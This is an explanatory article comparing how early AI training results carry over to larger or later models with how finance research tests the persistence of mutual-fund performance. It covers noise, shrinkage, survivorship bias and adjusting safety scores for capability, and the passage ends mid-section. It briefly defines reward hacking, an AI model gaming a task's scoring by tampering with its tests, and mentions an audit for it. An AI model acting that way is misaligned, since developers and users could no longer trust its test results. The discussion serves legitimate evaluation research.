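# Do Early Signs of AI Capability and Safety Persist in Larger and Later Models?

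## What does it mean for an early result to persist?

Groups that build AI language models first test most of their ideas with less computing than a full training run takes. They train a small model, train a large one briefly, or study a model they have already released, and then rely on the results when they build a bigger or newer one. An early result persists if it still holds in the new model. Finance researchers similarly ask whether investment funds that did well in the past continue to do well. In AI, the question applies to both how capable a model is and how safely it behaves.

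*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six language models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a typical decision. The team had to choose a mixture of training text from three candidates. One was 36.8% web pages and 4.1% worked examples of instructions and answers. Another had more worked examples (13.1%) and fewer web pages (23.0%). When the team trained small models on the mixtures, the one with more examples scored highest. It averaged 40.5 points over 13 tests of ability, against 36.6 for the web-heavy mixture, and it led every time the team checked during training.

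But the team planned to train much larger models than these, so it also trained a grid of 33 small models on each mixture, fitted trends to the results and extended them to the planned size. The largest planned run would need about 7,000 times as much computation as the largest run in the grid. At that size, the forecast put the web-heavy mixture ahead, 57.4 to 55.1. The team chose that mixture because of the forecast, even though its measurement had favoured the other one. Checking the choice directly would require training the rejected mixture at full size too, and small tests are meant to avoid that expense.

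### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A model's size is its number of parameters. The K2 models range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters.

The parameters start out random, and training gives them useful values. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes an enormous amount of text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field for policymakers, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The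 result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet good at acting as an assistant.

Post-training is all the training that comes after text prediction. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. Some developers, including the K2 Team, also call the last part of text prediction "mid-training" and use more carefully chosen text for it.

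Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The usual approximation is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. Take the small 3-billion-parameter model whose development Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) recounts. The company, which publishes open models and tools, trained it on 11 trillion tokens, but tested most design choices on a 1-billion-parameter model and 45 billion tokens. By the formula, the main run took over 700 times the compute of one test.

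Developers track training with two kinds of measurement, loss and benchmark scores. Loss is the model's average prediction error on text, calculated as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 2, using base-2 logarithms. Developers usually care most about validation loss, which they compute on text kept out of training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as GSM8K (about 1,300 school-level maths word problems) or HumanEval (164 small programming tasks).

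Neither loss nor benchmark performance is enough by itself. Hugging Face points out that training on Wikipedia yields a lower loss than training on web pages because the next word is easier to guess, but this doesn't make the model more capable. Benchmarks are closer to what people want from a model, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that small models' scores are noisy or no better than guessing. If two methods both score 25% on a test with four options per question, the result doesn't show which is better.

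A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through training. The K2 Team saves one about every 250 training steps, mainly so it can go back if something breaks, but a series of checkpoints also records how each ability developed. A seed is the number that fixes the random parts of a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs with the same recipe and different seeds get somewhat different scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares rerunning a recipe with a new seed to measuring the same object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. Without that check, researchers can't tell whether a higher score is due to a better method or to chance.

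This testing is expensive. Hugging Face spent 161,280 hours of chip time on tests and debugging, compared with 276,480 on the main run. At larger companies, final runs take up a much smaller share of computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and other research. Much of that money pays for evidence whose value depends on whether it carries over to larger or later models.

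### Four directions in which a result can carry over

The K2 case is about going from a small model to a large one. Researchers call a small model a proxy when they train it to learn what would be best for a large one. The same team relied more directly on its proxies when choosing the batch size, which is how much text the model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next. In three small models, halving the batch lowered the training loss by between 2.7% and 5.1%. On validation text the benefit was smaller, and one of the three models did very slightly worse. The team still halved the batch for its 375-billion-parameter model. It therefore adopted one small-scale winner and overruled another, each time based on what it expected to happen at a size where it had not yet run the comparison.

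A result may also persist, or fail to persist, from early to late in a single training run. Developers often keep the model at full size and stop training sooner. *No Second Run* (2026), from SII and Xinxu AI, stopped two pilot runs at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens before a main run of 11.8 trillion. *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (2026) uses a much smaller budget, with screening runs of a few minutes and confirmation runs of 12 hours, and warns that the order of the candidates in a short run may change with more time, another seed or another machine. Many training recipes also make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end, which lowers the loss. A short run that has finished its schedule is therefore not quite equivalent to a checkpoint from the middle of a long one, even if both have seen the same number of tokens.

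An early result may also need to persist from one training stage to the next. Developers want pretraining to produce a base model that is a good starting point for post-training. *No Second Run* argues that no single score can reveal this quality, and that a team can raise its current score in ways that harm the later stage, for instance by adding fine-tuning examples too early. For safety, the usual worry is that developers train in a behaviour, such as declining dangerous requests, and that later training on something else may weaken it. Researchers call this wash-out.

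The last direction is from one released generation to the next, say from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. These comparisons are the hardest to interpret because size, data and methods all change at once. Hugging Face had a working recipe from its previous model, SmolLM2, but had to check everything again when it moved from 1.7 to 3 billion parameters and added more languages and longer documents. An outsider comparing two generations of a commercial model usually can't separate the effects of the changes at all.

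Real decisions often mix these directions. The K2 forecast extrapolated to about 20 times the size of the largest model in its grid and about 340 times the largest amount of training text, so it relied at least as much on the trend holding over longer training as on it holding at larger sizes.

### Level, order and gap

Suppose a team compares two training methods, A and B, on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. It tests both methods on models with 100 million and 1 billion parameters, then forecasts the scores at 10 billion by assuming that the next tenfold increase in size will add as many points as the last one did. The team then trains both 10-billion-parameter models to check the forecasts, which teams can rarely afford to do. The numbers in this example are invented.

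| Model size | Method A | Method B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 10 billion, forecast | 54 | 52 | 2 |
| 10 billion, measured | 50 | 49 | 1 |

Only the order in the early result persisted. A is ahead of B at every size, but the gap shrank from six points to one. The level, meaning the score the team expected from the small models, was off by four points for A and three for B.

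Which of these matters depends on what somebody wants to do. If A and B need the same compute, a team choosing between them only needs to know the order. If A needs 10% more compute, the gap determines whether A is worth using, and a team that chose it expecting a six-point gain has made a poor choice. A company that promised its customers a score of 54 has a problem with the level, whichever method it chose. "The advantage persists at scale" could be an accurate or a misleading summary of this table, and readers can't tell which unless the writer says whether the order, the gap or the level persisted.

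A good forecast of the level doesn't guarantee a good choice either. Forecasts of 49.4 for A and 49.6 for B would each have been off by only 0.6 points, far less than the forecast in the table, but would have led to choosing the wrong method. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a large experiment on choosing training data, therefore measures prediction error and decision accuracy separately. Prediction error is the distance between the forecast score and the real one. Decision accuracy is the share of all possible pairs of options (300 pairs, for its 25 sets of training text) in which the small experiment correctly identifies the one that does better at the larger size.

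The gap has a formal definition too. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, borrow it from the study of cause and effect in the social sciences. For a training recipe ψ and a change a to that recipe, the effect of the change on an outcome y is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. Shrink the recipe to a small-scale version ψ′ and the effect may be different. The gap persists if τ is the same under ψ and ψ′, and the order persists if τ merely keeps its sign. König and colleagues stress that experiments on proxies alone can't settle whether either holds. Somebody has to train at the larger size.

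The formula uses averages because scores vary with the random seed, and the smaller the gap between A and B, the more likely this variation is to reverse their order. Magnusson and colleagues found that the scores of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in seed could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points. If the invented scores varied that much, the difference between one run of A and one run of B would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. A single comparison would then pick the wrong winner about 2% of the time if the true lead were six points, and about 36% of the time if it were one point. So if the last row of the table comes from one run of each, it is weak evidence that A is even still ahead.

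Whether the gap persists also depends on how we measure it. Suppose A scores 90 out of 100 and B scores 80 in small models, and they score 98 and 96 in large ones. A's lead falls from ten points to two, but B still makes twice as many errors as A. Researchers who compare training methods often prefer to measure the gap by how much compute A saves in reaching B's score.

### Capability signals and safety signals

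A capability signal measures what a model can do, such as its validation loss or the share of GSM8K problems it solves. A safety signal measures how a model tends to behave where bad behaviour could do harm. One example is the rate of sycophancy, or how often a model agrees with a user who is plainly mistaken. Another is the rate of reward hacking, or how often a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it (say, by tampering with the tests meant to check its program). The K2 Team audited its models for reward hacking separately from their benchmark scores.

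The level tends to matter more for safety signals than for capability signals. Suppose a training method halves how often a small model helps with dangerous requests, from 4% to 2%. In a large model, the same method might cut the rate from 30% to 15%. The order and the halving have both persisted, but a developer who expected 2% would be releasing a model that helps with dangerous requests more than seven times as often as expected.

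A low rate of bad behaviour in a small model is also hard to interpret, because the model may be either disinclined to misbehave or too weak to manage it. For example, a model that can't write a working program can't slip a clever cheat into one. König and colleagues make the general point that abilities that emerge only above a certain size can't be studied with proxies below that size. This kind of weakness leads to a bad score on a capability benchmark but a good score on many safety tests.

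## How do finance researchers test persistence, and what have they found?

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and buys shares or bonds with it. In an active fund, a manager decides what to buy and tries to beat a benchmark, such as the S&P 500 index of large American companies. An index fund holds what is in the benchmark and usually charges less. Investors often choose active funds by their track records, so researchers test whether good records last. They mostly look at order and gap. They don't expect the level to last, because most funds rise and fall with the market.

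### Counting repeat winners

The simplest test counts how many of the funds in the top half of one year's ranking finish in the top half again the next year. If past results carried no information, about half would. A fund that starts in the top half would then have a 1 in 16 chance (6.25%) of staying there for four more years. A fund that starts in the top quarter would have a 0.39% chance (0.25 to the fourth power) of staying in that quarter for four more years. Repeat rates are hard to interpret without these chance baselines.

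S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500, publishes such counts for American funds. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues followed the best funds of 2021 to the end of 2025. Of the 164 large-cap funds (those that buy shares in large companies) in the top quartile in 2021, a fifth stayed there through 2022, and none stayed through 2023.

The lack of survivors is poor evidence against skill, because luck alone would have kept only about 0.6 of the 164 funds in the top quartile for all four years. If the funds' results were independent, there would be about a 53% chance that none survived. Even if each fund's chance of repeating were 30% a year instead of 25%, there would still be no survivors about a quarter of the time. It is also possible to overlook evidence of skill. Three of 124 small-cap funds lasted the four years, which Ganti and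 colleagues report as "only 2%", but this is six times the chance rate.

The top half is more informative because more funds should survive by chance.

| Funds in the top half in 2021 | Number | Stayed there through 2025 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domestic share funds | 1,010 | 80 (7.9%) | 63 |
| Large-cap | 334 | 15 (4.5%) | 21 |
| Mid-cap | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 8 |
| Small-cap | 246 | 24 (9.8%) | 15 |
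| Multi-cap | 244 | 16 (6.6%) | 15 |

Ganti and colleagues emphasise the large-cap figure and conclude that outperformance tends to be luck. But domestic funds as a whole repeated their outperformance slightly more often than chance would predict. If the funds were independent, the large-cap shortfall would be 1.3 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and the excess for all domestic funds would be 2.2 standard deviations, which would be some evidence of persistence.

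The funds' results are clearly not independent of one another, though. Of the 334 large-cap funds in the top half in 2021, 196 stayed there in 2022. By chance, about half of those 196 would have dropped out in 2023, but 173 did. By contrast, of the 338 large-cap funds in the top half in 2023, 82% stayed there in 2024 and 49% stayed through 2025, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Results for the top quartile varied just as widely. Of the large-cap funds in the top quartile in 2023, 29% stayed there for two more years, when chance predicts 6.25%. A year earlier, Di Gioia, Ganti and Malinowski had reported 0% for the same test on the funds of 2022 (*U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024*). If the funds' results were independent, either figure would be nearly impossible by chance in groups of this size. But funds that hold similar shares do well or badly together, so 300 funds provide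 far less evidence than 300 coin flips, and a good run for one kind of share can make a hundred managers look skilled at once.

### Where the winners and losers ended up

A transition matrix shows where every fund went, including the losers. Researchers rank the funds in one period, rank them again in a later period that doesn't overlap with it, and record the share that moved from each starting position to each final one. Ganti and colleagues give this matrix for large-cap funds, with the years 2020 to 2022 as the first period and 2023 to 2025 as the second:

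| First period | Top quartile | 2nd | 3rd | Bottom | Merged or closed | Changed style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quartile | 6% | 17% | 28% | 26% | 7% | 16% |
| 2nd | 6% | 28% | 26% | 23% | 8% | 9% |
| 3rd | 27% | 25% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 11% |
| Bottom | 49% | 15% | 11% | 11% | 8% | 6% |

If earlier rank had made no difference, about 22% of the funds in each row would have finished in the top quartile. (The figure is below 25% because some funds closed or changed style.) Instead, 49% of the worst funds and only 6% of the best finished there, so in this case a worse record predicted better later performance.

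Collapsing the matrix into halves gives a winner-and-loser table, which researchers can summarise with one number, the cross-product ratio:

(winners that won again × losers that lost again) ÷ (winners that then lost × losers that then won).

A ratio of 1 means no relation, and anything above 1 means persistence. For these large-cap funds, the ratio is (92 × 86) ÷ (163 × 185), or 0.26. In the same scorecard's comparison of 2016–2020 with 2021–2025, the large-cap ratio is about 1.6. Both ratios depend heavily on which shares the market favoured in the years compared, so neither can be taken as a general result for large-cap funds.

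The last two columns matter because poorly performing funds disappear more often. Among all domestic share funds in the five-year comparison, 23% of the bottom quartile merged or closed, against 10% of the top quartile. Ganti and colleagues use a database that includes these funds, from the University of Chicago's Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP). Counting every fund, 12% of both the top and the bottom quartile finished in the top quartile five years later, so the earlier record made no difference. Excluding the funds that closed or changed style raises the figures to 17% for the top quartile and 23% for the bottom. An investor who saw only the surviving funds might conclude that past losers are the better investment. This is survivorship bias, and in other samples it can make results look more persistent than they are.

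The baseline must also account for funds that drop out. Ganti and colleagues write that half of the winners should repeat over consecutive five-year periods if performance is random, and that share funds fell well short of this. But 36% of the domestic funds in the top half had merged, closed or changed style by the end, so 50% was too high an expectation. Comparing winners with losers makes more sense. Among funds that began in the top half, 30% finished in the top half, compared with 29% of those that began in the bottom half.

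Bond funds were more consistent. High-yield bonds pay more because the borrowers are more likely to default. Among funds that buy them, 47% of the top quartile stayed there over the next five years, and 24% of the bottom quartile rose to the top. This may not be skill either, because a fund that always takes more risk than its rivals will tend to beat them whenever defaults are rare. To distinguish skill from risk-taking, researchers have to look at returns as well as ranks.

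### Hot hands

Counting repeat winners also ignores the size of a win, so a fund that finishes just above the median counts the same as one that beats it by 20 points. In *Hot Hands in Mutual Funds*, Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1993) used three tests that keep more of this information. They studied the quarterly returns of 165 American growth funds from 1974 to 1988, none of which charged a sales fee, so investors could switch between them cheaply.

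Their first test was a regression of later returns on earlier ones. For each quarter, they took the part of every fund's return that its own average or the market's movement didn't explain, which we can call u, and fitted

u(t) = k + a₁u(t−1) + a₂u(t−2) + … + a₈u(t−8) + error.

The coefficient a₁ measures how much of last quarter's surprise carries into this quarter, a₂ measures how much carries over from the quarter before that, and so on. The researchers fitted the equation separately for each of 52 quarters and averaged the 52 values of each coefficient. The first four averages were positive (0.05, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.11) and together too large to attribute to chance. The next three were negative. A fund that did 1 percentage point better than expected in one quarter gained about another 0.3 points over the following year, then lost about 0.1 points the year after.

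In their second test, Hendricks and colleagues checked whether an investor could profit from this. Every quarter, they ranked the funds by recent return, divided them into eight groups, and calculated what each group would earn an investor over the next quarter. Averaging over the dozen or so funds in each group cancels much of the luck in individual funds' returns. The result was strongest when they ranked funds on the past four quarters. After an adjustment for market risk, the best group beat the worst by 6 to 8 percentage points a year. Most of the evidence came from the worst group, which did significantly worse than standard benchmarks. The best group beat the benchmarks by a margin that could have been chance.

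The third test was a rank correlation, which measures whether the groups finished in the same order as they started. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n³ − n),

where n is the number of groups and d is the difference between a group's rank before and after. With eight groups in exactly the same order, Σd² is 0 and ρ is 1. With no relation, Σd² averages 84 and ρ averages 0. Hendricks and colleagues found an order so regular that chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. They borrowed the term "hot hands" from sport, where fans use it for players on a scoring streak.

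Brown and Goetzmann (1995), in *Performance Persistence*, confirmed part of this using data from 1976 to 1988 that were largely free of survivorship bias. Relative performance persisted even after they adjusted for risk, mostly because funds that lagged the S&P 500 kept lagging it. The effect depended on the time period, and many managers' results moved together. They concluded that a common strategy was responsible. If so, the streaks came from a type of stock that many funds held, and a test of skill would have to remove its effect.

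### Why the hot hands were mostly momentum

Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, did this with a much larger sample of 1,892 stock funds between 1962 and 1993, including 582 that no longer existed. Each January he sorted the funds into ten groups by the past year's return and held each group for a year. Funds that disappeared during the year stayed in the average until then. The top group beat the bottom group by about 8 percentage points a year, about a third of the 24-point gap in the year used for ranking.

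He then asked how much of the 8 points any investor could have earned by holding the same kinds of shares without a manager. His four-factor model splits a fund's monthly return above the interest on short-term government debt into

r = α + b·RMRF + s·SMB + h·HML + p·PR1YR + e.

RMRF is the return of the whole share market, also measured above that interest rate. Each of the other three factors is the return of one group of shares minus that of another: small companies minus large ones (SMB), companies that are cheap relative to their accounting value minus expensive ones (HML), and last year's winning shares minus last year's losing shares (PR1YR). The coefficients b, s, h and p measure how strongly the fund moves with each factor, and e is the month's unexplained noise. Alpha (α) is the average return that these simple strategies don't explain, and researchers treat it as the measure of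 skill.

The last factor mattered most. Shares that did well over the past year tend to keep doing well for a while, which economists call momentum. During Carhart's period, last year's winning shares beat last year's losing shares by an average of 0.82 percentage points a month. A fund in the top tenth usually got there by owning many of those winning shares, so if it keeps them, it will probably do well again. In the year after ranking, the top group's momentum coefficient was 0.29 and the bottom group's was −0.09. Multiplying the difference of 0.38 by 0.82 gives 0.31 points a month, almost half of the 0.67-point gap between the groups.

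Carhart also found evidence that the managers were not skilled at picking shares with momentum. The top group's momentum coefficient fell to 0.14 a year later, so these funds were not following a momentum strategy consistently. With thousands of shares and hundreds of funds, some funds will hold last year's winners by chance. Funds that did seem to follow the strategy earned no more than others after costs. More than 80% of the funds in the top tenth were no longer there the next year, and the differences in return between the groups had mostly disappeared after one year, except for the worst funds.

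The four factors explained 4.6 of the 8 points, differences in fees 0.7, and trading costs about 1. Nearly all of the remaining 1.7 points came from the worst funds. The unexplained gap between the top tenth and the second-worst tenth was only 0.1 points a year. The worst tenth charged fees of 1.92% a year, compared with about 1.1% for most of the other groups, but did badly even after allowing for that. So the clearest persistence in Carhart's data was in poor performance, as Brown and Goetzmann had also found.

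Carhart also ran Spearman's test on the alphas of his ten groups and couldn't reject the hypothesis that their order was random. He pointed out that the test gives all the groups equal weight, so it can easily miss persistence that exists only at the extremes.

The one-year pattern didn't last. *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?* (Choi and Zhao, 2021) reproduced Carhart's result for 1963 to 1993, but found no significant persistence when it ran the same test on 1994 to 2018. In the later period, the kinds of shares that had boosted past winners' returns did less well, and past winners held fewer of them. Past winners also did worse relative to funds of the same style. The effect was already fading when Carhart's paper appeared and investors could act on it.

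### How many funds are skilled, and how many are lucky?

Even after adjusting for factors, persistence tests can miss skilled managers. Fama and French (2010) point out in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* that a ranking on short-term returns is largely noise. If most of the funds in the winners' group are there by luck, the group will do about as well as any other the next year, even if it includes a few very good managers. Fama and French therefore tested whether more funds had excellent records over their whole histories than luck would produce.

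Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005) had already tried this with a method called the bootstrap in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, published in 2006. They first fitted Carhart's model to each fund and saved the monthly noise e. They then drew months from that noise at random, with repeats allowed, and built an artificial history for the fund in which its true alpha was zero. When they fitted the model to this history, they usually got a nonzero alpha, purely because of which months they had drawn. They did this for every fund to simulate an industry without skill, and ran the whole simulation 1,000 times.

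Of 1,788 funds with at least five years of data, luck alone should have given nine an alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 achieved it. That suggests about 20 of the 29 had some skill, although the method can't identify which ones. Kosowski and colleagues also repeated tests like Carhart's with bootstrapped significance levels. They found that the top tenth of funds by past alpha continued to earn a positive alpha, contrary to Carhart's conclusion.

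Fama and French reached a much more pessimistic conclusion using a similar method, data from 1984 to 2006, and 10,000 simulations. After costs, they found few funds whose records suggested enough skill to cover their fees. One difference is how the two teams drew their artificial histories. Kosowski and colleagues' main version reshuffled each fund's noise separately. Fama and French drew whole months, with every fund's result for that month, as the economist John Cochrane explains in notes on their paper. Their artificial funds therefore had good and bad months together, as real ones do. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods and found that the Kosowski version gives narrow confidence intervals, which make a high alpha look less likely to be luck. However, Kosowski and colleagues also ran a version that allowed for links between funds, and say their results held.

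The teams agree more closely on how managers perform before fees. Fama and French found both good and bad managers by this measure, and estimated that true alphas vary with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. On that estimate, roughly one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25%, and about one in forty has a true alpha above 2.5%. So some managers are skilled, but the effect of their skill is mostly small compared with the noise in returns and the fees investors pay.

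Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated the share of skilled funds directly. Suppose 75% of funds have a true alpha of zero, and 5% of those funds pass a test for positive alpha by luck. Lucky funds then make up 0.75 × 5%, or 3.75%, of all funds. If 5.6% of all funds pass, only about 1.9% are skilled. Barras and colleagues estimated the zero-alpha share from the funds' p-values. A p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Funds with no true alpha have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while very good or bad funds have p-values near 0. Nearly all funds with high p-values therefore have zero alpha, so researchers can use their number to estimate how many zero-alpha funds there are in total.

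After costs, the method classed 75.4% of 2,076 funds from 1975 to 2006 as zero-alpha, 24.0% as unskilled, and 0.6% as skilled, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before fees, the skilled share was 9.6%, so most of the funds with good managers kept the gains or wasted them. The skilled share after fees fell from 14.4% in early 1990 to 0.6% in late 2006.

The "zero-alpha" group in these results includes funds whose returns are too noisy to classify. In *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019) simulated funds with a true alpha of either +2% or -2% a year, and the method classed 65% of them as zero-alpha. An extra 2% a year would matter a lot to an investor. The 0.6% estimate is therefore probably too low, but it's hard to know by how much.

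### Skill without persistence

A lead may disappear because it came from luck, but Jonathan Berk and Richard Green proposed another explanation in 2004. In their model, investors send more money to managers whose good results suggest skill. Managers run short of good ideas as their funds grow, so each extra dollar earns less. Investors keep adding money until they can expect no more from a fund than from its benchmark.

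Suppose a manager can find $10 million of extra profit a year, whatever the fund's size, and charges a 1% fee. With $200 million to invest, the fund beats its benchmark by 5% before the fee and 4% after it. Investors see this and add money until the fund reaches $1 billion. The same $10 million is then only 1% of the fund, and the fee takes all of it. Every test in this section would find no persistence, even though the manager is as skilled as before. The benefit now goes to the fund company, whose yearly fees have risen from $2 million to $10 million.

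Barras and colleagues found movements of this kind. Among the funds that attracted the most new money, 18% were skilled over the five years ending with the year of the inflow, but only 2.4% were skilled over the next five. This doesn't prove that the money caused the decline, since investors also chase lucky funds, whose results would have fallen anyway. But the false-discovery method is meant to remove lucky funds, so the drop is stronger evidence than a simple fall in returns would be.

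Competition may erode a lead in a similar way. *What Determines Fund Performance Persistence* (2019) presents evidence from international data that where the fund industry is more competitive, winners are less likely to repeat and losers are more likely to stay at the bottom.

Fama and French say their results reject most of Berk and Green's predictions about returns. If money moved as freely as in the model, investors in active funds should roughly break even against the benchmark, but the average fund in their data trailed it by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points a year after costs. Persistently bad funds are also hard to explain with the model, because investors should leave them. But even if the model is wrong about some funds, it still weakens the inference that managers lack skill when their high returns disappear. To tell a lucky manager from a skilled one who attracted too much money, researchers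 need to know how the fund's size and fees changed as well as its returns.

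## Which fund tests can be used on AI results?

Researchers can use most fund tests on AI results if they replace funds with models or training methods, and years with model sizes, training stages or generations. The tests deal with five problems that AI developers also have.

| Problem in fund research | Counterpart in AI | What researchers can borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in a year's returns | Noise from seeds and benchmark questions | Chance baselines |
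| Hundreds of funds, some with lucky records | Many methods tried, and the best one kept | Shrinkage, false-discovery estimates |
| Funds that closed | Unpublished failures, abandoned runs, withdrawn models | Counting everything that started |
| Returns that came from the market | Safety scores that came from general capability | Factor adjustment |
| Money crowding into winning funds | Rivals copying a method or training towards a benchmark | Separating a lost lead from a lost effect |

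### Luck and noise

Of the things fund tests check for, luck has the closest counterpart in AI results. A benchmark score depends partly on the training seed, on randomness in the model's answers, and on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed for generating answers. On AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 questions, scores varied by up to 15 percentage points across seeds.

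Better measurement removes some of this noise. On HumanEval, the scores of two models that each solve about half of the tasks must differ by about 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Wang (2025) calculated in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that comparing the models question by question and averaging several answers to each question reduces this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

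But that doesn't show whether training the same model again would give the same result. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from sampling questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, calculates that establishing that one method is better than another takes 16 seeds per method for a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Under the usual conventions for statistical power, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. Other kinds of training may be less noisy, but halving the gain always quadruples the number of seeds needed.

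Some benchmarks are also better than others at showing persistence. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) divided the spread of scores between models by the variation between the last few checkpoints of a run. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how accurately small models' results identified the better training data. Neither the spread nor the variation alone predicted that accuracy well. So when a ranking fails to persist, the benchmark may be the cause.

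### Why the best method fades on retest

Noise is a bigger problem when a team tries many methods and keeps the best. Let θ be a method's true effect relative to the average of all the methods tried. The team observes x = θ + e, where e is noise. Suppose the true effects have standard deviation τ and the noise has standard deviation σ.

To estimate θ from x, we can regress one on the other. The slope is the covariance of θ and x divided by the variance of x. The noise is unrelated to the true effect, so the covariance is τ² and the variance is τ² + σ². This gives

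E[θ | x] = x × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²),

which is exact if the effects and the noise follow normal distributions. Statisticians call this shrinkage towards the mean, because the best estimate is always closer to the average than the observed score is.

Suppose a team tries 20 methods, with τ = 0.5 points and σ = 1 point. The observed scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.12 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring method appears about 2.1 points better than average. The shrinkage factor is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2, so its expected true lead is only about 0.4 points. When the team tests the method again, it should expect four fifths of the lead to disappear, even though the method works as well as before. The top-scoring method also has about a 17% chance of being worse than average.

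If 20 methods were all equally effective, the best would still finish about 1.9 points ahead by chance, so a lead of 2.1 points is very weak evidence that any of them works. AI researchers can check this more directly than finance researchers, who simulate a fund industry in which no manager has skill. AI researchers can train the ordinary recipe with 20 seeds and see how far ahead the best run finishes.

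Running more seeds per method shrinks the top-scoring method's apparent lead but raises its expected true lead. With four seeds each, the top-scoring method appears 1.3 points ahead, and its expected true lead is 0.7. With 16 seeds each, the apparent lead is 1.0 and the expected true lead is 0.8.

The noise that causes shrinkage also lowers the correlation between early and late results. In the example with one seed, the first test and an identical retest would have a correlation of only about 0.2, even though every true effect persists perfectly. A correlation of 0.2 between small and large models with similar noise would therefore be no evidence that effects failed to persist. Researchers should first repeat the small test at the same size to learn how much agreement is possible.

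Hochlehnert and colleagues found a real case of fading when they retested several 1.5-billion-parameter models whose developers had reported better mathematical reasoning after reinforcement learning. The improvements fell within the range of the starting model's scores across different random seeds. The original gains were therefore poor evidence that the methods had an effect, though the retest doesn't prove that they had none.

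### Missing models and copied methods

Some fund databases include closed funds, but AI has no comparable register of training runs, so researchers often can't tell how many methods failed before the one in a paper succeeded. Even public rankings can have large gaps. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about two standard deviations of noise above its true level, so the model would seem to have declined in a later test.

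Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had silently stopped appearing in the comparisons, while the site officially listed only 47 as retired. A study of persistence that used only the models still on such a site would therefore have survivorship bias. Some of the researchers had submitted models to the site and thought it had treated them unfairly, but the counts don't depend on that.

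Crowding can lower a fund's own returns as more money flows in, but a training method that saves 10% of compute still saves 10% after rivals copy it. Its inventor loses only the lead. Researchers can distinguish a lost lead from a method that has become less effective by comparing the method with a fixed old recipe as well as with current rivals.

Training towards a benchmark is more like a true loss, because the score rises by more than the ability behind it. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test made from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. New questions can show how much of such a gain is real. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did much worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which suggests overfitting to the older test. Scores could also drop because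 the new test is harder, so the comparison should include models that had no special training for either test.

### Adjusting safety scores for general capability

A fund can beat its rivals by taking more risk, and a model can similarly score better on a safety benchmark by being more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

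They first computed a single capability score for each model from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the benchmark results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is its value on that combination. The score accounted for 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models.

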